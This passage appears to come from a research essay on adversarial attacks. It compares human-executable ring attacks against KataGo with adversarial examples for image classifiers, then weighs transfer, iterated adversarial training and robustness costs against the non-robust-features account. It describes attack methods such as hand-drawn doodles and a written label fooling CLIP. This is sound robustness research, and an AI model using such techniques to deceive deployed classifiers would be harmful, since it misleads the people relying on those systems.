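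### Does the account require features that people cannot understand?

These games seem at first to conflict with the 2019 account. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but Go players can explain a ring attack to one another and then carry it out.

But understanding an attack is different from understanding the feature it exploits. Pelrine knows which shape causes the error and which way the error goes. Under the account's definition, the feature is whatever function the network computes from the board, and nobody has yet identified that function. If it is the repeated count that Wu proposed, people will be able to understand it too, since anyone can work through such a count with a pencil.

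The formal definition also doesn't include incomprehensibility, which follows only from limiting the attacker to invisible changes. Go stones are visible, and some attacks on image classifiers use visible changes too.

### Fooling an image classifier by hand

Nobody could make the panda's static by hand, because a person could neither work out its roughly 150,000 tiny adjustments nor paint them accurately.

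Visible attacks need less precision. Researchers have computed patterns that fool recognition software and put them on spectacle frames, T-shirts, caps and stickers. A person only has to wear or place the object, but a computer must design the pattern and a machine must make the object.

Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, designed adversarial examples that people can draw with a marker pen instead of printing. Their program uses full access to a classifier to find a few straight black lines that change its answer when drawn over a picture. On 500 photographs, four computed lines changed the answer in 54.8% of cases and nine lines in 81.8%. To allow for unsteady hands, the program can randomly shift the ends of each line and erase parts of it during the search, keeping lines that still work.

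Four people without special training then copied such lines onto printed photographs. The hand-drawn lines changed the answer in 77.8% of cases with the allowance for drawing errors and 46.2% without it, counting only pictures where the computed lines had worked and the scanned original had kept its label. Using more lines made the computed versions succeed more often but the hand-drawn ones less often, probably because more lines are harder to copy accurately. In another test, four students copied a pattern in black tape around a paper cup. The classifier had labelled the cup a beer glass with 87% confidence, but it gave a different answer for every student's version.

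These people copied a separate computed design for each picture, whereas a Go player can apply one idea to a new game. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, came closer to the Go case. They computed short black curves that fooled a classifier and asked 20 people to copy them by hand. With three curves per picture, the computed curves fooled the classifier on 247 of 400 pictures, and the hand-drawn copies worked on 208 of those.

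Nara and Matsui then looked for rules in the successful drawings. One rule was that drawing three small circles on a helicopter makes the classifier call it an airplane. Another was that drawing a single line on a wrench makes the classifier call it an umbrella. They followed these rules to draw doodles on other pictures, without computing anything new, and fooled the classifier again. They give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the rules are.

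Some of the errors make sense to a person. In one picture of a crab, the doodle covered the part the classifier had relied on. A map of the classifier's attention then centred on one of the crab's legs, which looks like an ant's leg, and the classifier labelled the picture "ant".

The doodles seem more specific to one network than the ring attack is. Hand-drawn doodles made for one classifier fooled a classifier of a different design in at most 27% of cases.

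People can also fool some image classifiers with written labels, without computing a design. In a 2021 demonstration, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text, classified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. Anyone who knows that CLIP responds to words in a picture can invent another example. Like the ring attack, this takes one fact about the program and a skill people already have, in this case writing.

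### Can people sense what fools the machine?

The contrast with Go would also be weaker if people could partly sense the patterns that fool image classifiers. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* by asking people to "think like a machine". Their first experiment used 48 artificial pictures that look meaningless or abstract but that the classifier AlexNet labels as familiar things, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each of 200 participants saw every picture with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other pictures, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

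Later experiments used other kinds of attack, including handwritten digits with altered pixels and photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. Most participants again did better than chance. With pictures that look like coloured television static, they improved over the eight trials, so practice may help people anticipate a classifier's errors.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement than the original summary suggested. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many participants beat chance. In a version with 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches in 48 pictures to beat chance, and about 90% did. On average, however, participants matched AlexNet on only about 10% of the pictures, where chance was 2%. On the altered digits, average agreement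 was 16%, where chance was 11%.

People's agreement with AlexNet also depended on the wrong options they were offered. One picture shows a bright orange curve, which AlexNet labels a volcano. That label is easy to guess when the other options are unrelated objects, but Dujmović and colleagues offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also have a bright orange curve. With four options chosen this way for each of ten pictures, agreement fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random options. Chance alone would give 25%. People were apparently using colour and shape to rule out implausible answers, while AlexNet was more than 99% confident of one label among 1,000.

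None of these pictures tests whether people can sense the panda's static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* itself expresses doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, even if given only two labels to choose from. It contrasts the panda with a colourful sticker that makes classifiers mistake a banana for a toaster and also looks quite like a toaster to people.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested faint changes to ordinary photographs. In the most informative experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a different class such as "truck", though the photograph showed neither. Some rounds asked which version looked more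 like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Participants' preferences changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted version.

The smallest change was two brightness levels out of 255, about twice the size of the change to the panda image. At that size, people chose the version predicted by the attack 52% of the time, while a neural network that wasn't used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but unlikely to be chance, and it grew with the size of the change. Even when the changes were eight times as large as the smallest, people asked to name a single altered picture made relatively few mistakes.

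Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The static affects human vision as well as networks, which supports the 2019 account's claim that it carries information about the class it imitates. The word "incomprehensible" is therefore slightly too strong. But a bias of two percentage points is too small for anyone to tell what a classifier will call a picture by looking at it.

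### Seeing, predicting and producing an error

The comparison between Go and images involves three abilities a person may have: seeing the right answer, predicting how the program will get it wrong, and producing such an error at will. The table compares these abilities across attacks.

| Attack | Sees the right answer | Predicts the program's error | Produces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint static | Yes | Barely better than chance between two options | No |
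| Printed sticker | Yes | Sometimes, if it resembles the wrong class | Only by placing a computed design |
| Computed marker lines | Yes | Not tested | Only by copying a computed design |
| Doodles that follow a rule | Yes | Yes, in the reported examples | Yes, in the reported examples |
| Written label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ring, original KataGo | Yes, with some Go training | Yes | Yes |
| Ring, retrained KataGo | Yes, with some Go training | Partly | Yes, after repeated attempts |

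People can see the right answer in both the Go exploit and adversarial images, since an attack that also fooled people would not produce an adversarial example. If anything, the right answer is easier to see in images, because recognising a panda takes no special training, unlike judging a Go position.

The ring and the panda do differ in whether a person can predict the error. A player who sees KataGo's ring in danger can expect KataGo to rate it as safe, whereas someone looking at the altered panda has no reason to expect a classifier to answer "gibbon". The error is easier to predict when the image contains a sticker that looks like a toaster, and as predictable as KataGo's when it contains a written label.

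The ring exploit differs from a range of image attacks in how people produce the error. In attacks that use stickers or marker lines, a computer designs the pattern and people apply it. Pelrine learned from a computer's games, but then had to create a new trap in each game while the opponent chose half the moves. People can also make new image examples by themselves with rule-based doodles or written labels, though a photograph doesn't respond as an opponent does.

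People can therefore carry out an attack by hand when its trigger is visible and general, but not when it needs a precise calculation. Image attacks include both kinds. Written labels also show that a useful, non-robust feature can be easy to understand. The word on an object is usually good evidence of what the object is, but anyone can attach a misleading label. If the perturbation set includes sticking a note on the object, this feature fits the 2019 definition as well as any invisible texture does.

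People's ability to carry out the Go exploit by hand therefore isn't evidence against the non-robust-features account, but it adds to the evidence that KataGo's error doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of stones or sequence of moves. Pelrine's rings differed from game to game, and some had obvious defects, yet the original programs still misjudged them.

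## Do transfer and retraining in Go match what the account predicts?

Transfer and retraining in Go only partly match the account. It predicts that an attack on one model will often work on another trained on similar data, and that adversarial training will make a model stop relying on brittle patterns, while somewhat reducing its ordinary accuracy. Separately trained Go programs do seem to misjudge rings in the same way, but an adversary trained against one program rarely beats another. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the attacks it was trained on, but newly trained adversaries kept beating it with other rings.

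### Programs the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it on either. Both programs used their final networks and deep search, settings at which they won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues later tried the same adversary on their vision transformer.

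| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, which it trained against | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% (8 of 132 games) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts (its term for visits) | 3.5% (5 of 142 games) |
| Vision transformer | 512 visits | 2.5% |

With so few wins, the true win rate could be from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Deep search does not explain the low rates, because KataGo still lost 82% of its games at a million visits. But the wins are too frequent to be ordinary, since a player of about 17 kyu has no real chance against any of these programs.

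This is poor transfer by the standards of image attacks. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary attacks fooled a newly trained classifier 52% to 83% of the time, while attacks designed to exploit one network's bugs fooled it less than 2% of the time. The Go win rates are much closer to the second figure. If they were the only evidence, the ring error would look like a quirk of KataGo.

### A shared error and a memorised route

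Wu's tests suggest otherwise, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo made the same gross errors as KataGo on finished ring positions.

The two results are compatible because winning at Go requires more than the opponent misjudging a position. An image attacker gives the classifier a finished image, whereas a Go adversary first has to get a surrounded ring onto the board, which depends on its opponent's replies. Wu's explanation is that the programs choose differently among moves that look almost equally good. A program that is far ahead has many such moves, and any of them might spoil the trap. The adversary also predicts its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so against another program its search repeatedly plans for moves the opponent doesn't play.

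An attack can have a low win rate against other programs even if they all share the error it exploits, because small differences in their replies compound over a long game. For illustration, suppose the trap depends on 55 replies, and another program would make each of them 95% of the time. The whole sequence then works in 0.95⁵⁵ of games, or about 6%, even if the program misjudges every ring that reaches the board.

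Other results also distinguish the victim's error from the adversary's ability to reach positions that trigger it. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary further so that it could beat a newer KataGo network, then played it against its original victim again. Its win rate against that victim had fallen from 97.3% to 55.8%. The victim had not changed and misjudged rings exactly as before, so the win rate fell because the adversary had become worse at leading it into them.

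The pass attack is an even clearer case. As the adversary trained against the newest KataGo network, it learned to make that particular network pass, and its win rate against an older one fell to around 22%. Yet the older network was so easy to exploit that, without search, it lost every game to an opponent playing random moves.

Ju and colleagues started their games with the ring already on the board, which removed almost all of the route to it. The adversary won 70.44% of these games against a convolutional network it had never played. That network was much weaker than Leela Zero, which probably explains some of the gap between 70% and 6%.

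The gift attack follows the same pattern. The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 KataGo network or the transformer, even when these networks used only four visits per move. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions it creates, and he thinks the adversary specialises in setting up those positions against one victim.

Human players have beaten several of these programs by building rings of stones, adapting their moves to each opponent. This is what one would expect if the programs share an error and the trained adversary has trouble reaching positions that expose it.

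Win rates from an empty board are therefore a poor measure of transfer in the account's sense. A closer equivalent would be to run every program on the same few hundred ring positions and count the errors. Wu's check was an informal version of this.

### Programs that made their own training games

Shared training data cannot explain why Go networks fail alike, though it may explain why image networks do, since those often learn from the same photographs. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo and the transformer each learned from their own self-play games, and Ju and colleagues' networks learned from human games.

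The account requires only similar data, not a shared dataset, and strong programs play similar games because the rules and the demands of good play are the same for all of them. The programs also all learn to predict the winner and a good next move, and Li and colleagues found that the training objective matters for transfer between image models. A shared error here is therefore consistent with the account.

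It is less clear that the account explains the error. Under the account, two image networks learn the same pattern because it is present in both sets of pictures. But the Go programs' games are alike partly because large rings hardly ever occur in them. Two networks could go wrong on rings because they learned the same shortcut for judging groups, which fits the account loosely, or because neither was trained on enough rings to learn anything about them.

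The direction of the errors is modest evidence for a shared shortcut. Networks that were merely unfamiliar with rings might rate some too safe and others too weak, but in nearly all the known errors the network rates the ring too safe. However, the ring's owner usually holds most of the board in these games, so a network that fell back on counting territory would err in the same direction. A stronger test would be whether separately trained programs fail on the same rings and by similar amounts, for instance whether their errors depend in the same way on the ring's length and liberties.

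### Training KataGo on rings

Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in mid-December 2022. He started about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, some picked from the adversary's games and others added by hand. As online players found other kinds of ring that fooled the program, he included those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This small amount of retraining worked well against the original attack. The adversary had won every game against patched KataGo without search, but against the May 2023 network it won 5.9% of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. KataGo networks of three different designs improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

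Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against the retrained networks. It still won by capturing rings, but it now tended to build them at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against two later networks:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | New training for the adversary (days on one V100 processor) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
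|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The June 2022 adversary started from random weights. The May 2023 adversary continued from it, and the last two continued from the May 2023 one. Including earlier training, each of the last three adversaries took 9% to 13% of the compute used to train its victim.

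Each round of retraining worked against the attack it targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. KataGo also learned faster than it had the first time. But a third cyclic adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings, then beat the May 2024 network in most games. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

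The win rates in the table depend on which attack each adversary happened to find, so they may not mean that KataGo became easier to beat as its training on rings went on. The oblong-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained specifically against that network, so the network was weaker than its own row suggests. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had settled on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. All these win rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

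The defence appears to have helped. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the work, describes the December 2023 network as harder to attack but not fully defended. None of the later adversaries matched the original's 97.3%. The one trained against the December network nearly always built the same shape inside its ring, perhaps because few other shapes still worked.

Wang and colleagues also found that progress against the May 2023 network was slow. They roughly extrapolated that the adversary might need about 10,000 processor-days to win 90% of its games, and suggested that with much more training of this kind, KataGo might take too much computation to exploit. The 2024 result makes that look optimistic. By then KataGo had done nearly five times as much training since the ring positions were introduced as the May 2023 network had, yet an adversary reached a 75% win rate in less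 than 365 processor-days.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used a collection of positions that Wu updated only occasionally. Tseng and colleagues tried something closer to the adversarial training used on images, in which the attacker keeps adapting to the model. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the victim until its win rate against the current adversary stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget ordinary Go.
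2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its compute budget.

In each of the nine training rounds, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also held its gains against earlier adversaries, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies.

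The victim did much worse against the ninth adversary, which the researchers trained last and never used for defence. That adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. Including all earlier rounds, the adversary's training used 26% as much compute as the victim's.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the stones inside the rings differed. The first adversary tended to build a small living group and the second a very large one. The seventh and eighth built inner groups involving ko fights, and the ninth converged on a small diamond of stones. A person defends against all of these in the same way and finds none harder than the others, but the victim had to learn them more or less one at a time.

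The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. One started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, but it still learned to build them. After training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final victim, it won 81% of its games against that victim at 512 visits. This adversary gets its opponent to link a ring with bamboo joints. In one game described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102.

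The other fresh adversary passes for its first few moves and then builds a more conventional ring. It won 91% at 512 visits.

The bamboo-joint and gift attacks won only 4% and 5% of games when the victim searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggests that these attacks exploit limited look-ahead by delaying the collapse just long enough that the network fails to detect it. If so, the 81% win rate is weaker evidence of a lasting blind spot than the 42% that the ninth adversary achieved against 128 times as much search.

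The fresh adversaries may also not have trained for long enough. The original adversary improved little against deep search for most of its training and then improved abruptly, so a low win rate may reflect when training stopped more than the strength of the defence.

Nine rounds is very few compared with image research. Adversarial training of an image classifier computes a new attack for every batch of pictures, which is practical because each attack takes only a few calculations. In Go, each new attack took between 238 and 1,195 processor-days. The attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defences, and Tseng and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program.

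The retraining results are only limited evidence against the account, because its prediction applies to a model trained against the worst available change at every step, and nobody has come close to doing that in Go. A brittle feature could survive nine rounds of retraining because the training was too weak to remove it.

### What the defence costs in ordinary play

Adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than four percentage points, but a Go program should not have to play worse in ordinary games in order to judge rings correctly.

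The victim from the nine rounds became slightly weaker, though it remained far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it was 107 Elo points below the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and it lost 66% of its games to that network when both used the same amount of search.

This loss does not show that the network had given up something useful. It could have been weakened by playing nearly a fifth of its new games against an opponent that plays terrible Go, by training under a single scoring rule, or by training without several of KataGo's usual methods. The researchers chose such a high share of adversarial games expecting to lose some strength. In preliminary experiments, the victim often lost more strength when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data.

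KataGo's official networks spent a far smaller share of their games on rings and kept getting stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the December 2023 one with the same amount of search. No one trained an otherwise identical network without the ring positions, so the ring training could still have reduced its strength slightly. But there is no sign of the steady tradeoff between accuracy and robustness that image researchers see. On this point, the weakness to rings looks more like a fault to repair than a helpful but fragile pattern that the network has to give up.

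### New attacks after robust training elsewhere

That the attack returns after retraining is less distinctive, because robust training on images often protects only against the kind of change used in training. Gilmer and colleagues found this when they altered the background of handwritten digits.

A closer parallel comes from *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studied a decoder, a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A trained attacker fooled the decoder in 91.2% of attempts. After adversarial training, the same attacker succeeded in 16.2%, while the decoder's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

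The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch against the improved decoder. Successful attacks at the old weak point had fallen by 96%, but the new attacker found a different weak point and concentrated on it. Much the same happened with KataGo. Unlike KataGo, though, the decoder lost some ordinary accuracy, as image classifiers do.

Robust training also makes it hard to judge a defence by old attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that also underlies self-play. It tested each defence against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An attack tuned to one defence may therefore make a different defence look much safer than it is.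 In Go, KataGo's May 2023 network won all 400 games against the old adversary at 1,600 visits, but lost nearly half its games against the retrained one at 4,096 visits.

New weak points thus appear after robust training in very different kinds of systems. They are consistent with a model having either many brittle features or many separate defects, so they provide little evidence for choosing between the account and its rivals.

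### One weakness or many?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the online essay under which Wu posted his counting hypothesis, set out two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some adversarial training could fix. Or it might make a huge number of misjudgements, so that someone could always train a new adversary to find another. In the 2019 account's terms, rings might expose either a single brittle feature, which robust training ought to remove, or a large family of positions that the network has to learn piece by piece.

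The attacks are too similar for the misjudgements to be scattered at random. All nine adversaries attacked rings, as did both fresh ones and all three that beat KataGo's retrained official networks. The gift attack is the only clear exception. If KataGo had thousands of unrelated faults of similar size, adversaries with different starting points and victims would be unlikely to keep finding the same one.

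But the results do not fit a single feature that training could switch off either. A network that had learned to discount that feature, or to recognise a closed loop, should have defended better against every ring, whatever stones were inside. KataGo's training did generalise a little. During the nine rounds, the victims never played the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network, yet they became steadily better at resisting it until the fourth round, then stopped improving.

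The two lines of defended networks also ended up with partly different gaps. The December 2023 network had trained on Wu's positions, and the victim from the nine rounds had trained on games against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues tested attacks made for one against the other:

- The ninth adversary, trained against the nine-round victim, won 66% of its games against the December network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.
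- The bamboo-joint adversary, trained against the same victim, won only 4% against the December network at 256 visits.
- The adversary trained against the December network won 5% against the nine-round victim.

Some rings therefore beat both networks, while others beat only the one they were made for. Part of this difference may again come from how the adversaries reach the ring position, because the ninth adversary might be better at building rings against unfamiliar opponents.

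The most likely reading combines the two possibilities. The network seems to judge groups that form rings by one faulty method, and retraining has added exceptions for the rings in its training data without replacing that method. This would explain why the attacks always return to rings and why a new inner shape is enough to make them work again. It also fits Wu's view that a correct method is harder to learn than the usual one. If rings remain rare in training, learning a few exceptions may reduce the error more easily than learning a new way of counting.

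This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on rings hardly changed the network's early layers, which presumably compute basic facts about groups. But the networks they examined had only recently started that training, and no one has published the same comparison for a network trained on rings for years.

On this reading, retraining works less well in Go than the account predicts. Retraining can lower an image classifier's weight on a brittle feature for every picture that contains it. KataGo needs its judgement of liberties in every fight, so it has to learn when that judgement fails. So far it has learned this for one kind of ring of stones at a time.

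### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest official one with easily found attack results. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger network design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed substantial changes. No published test of the cyclic attack has turned up for the transformers that joined KataGo's main run in August 2026.

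In an All Things Go podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted as an article, Wu said that newer networks handle most of the old ring positions but have not solved the underlying problem. Every earlier round of retraining also produced a network that handled the known rings well, and the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues shows that changing the architecture does not guarantee a solution either.

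Training a new adversary against one of the 2026 networks would be informative. If the adversary won with another kind of ring, KataGo would still be learning exceptions. If it could win only by a very different method, or needed nearly as much compute to train as KataGo did, the network would probably have learned what a closed loop does to a group.
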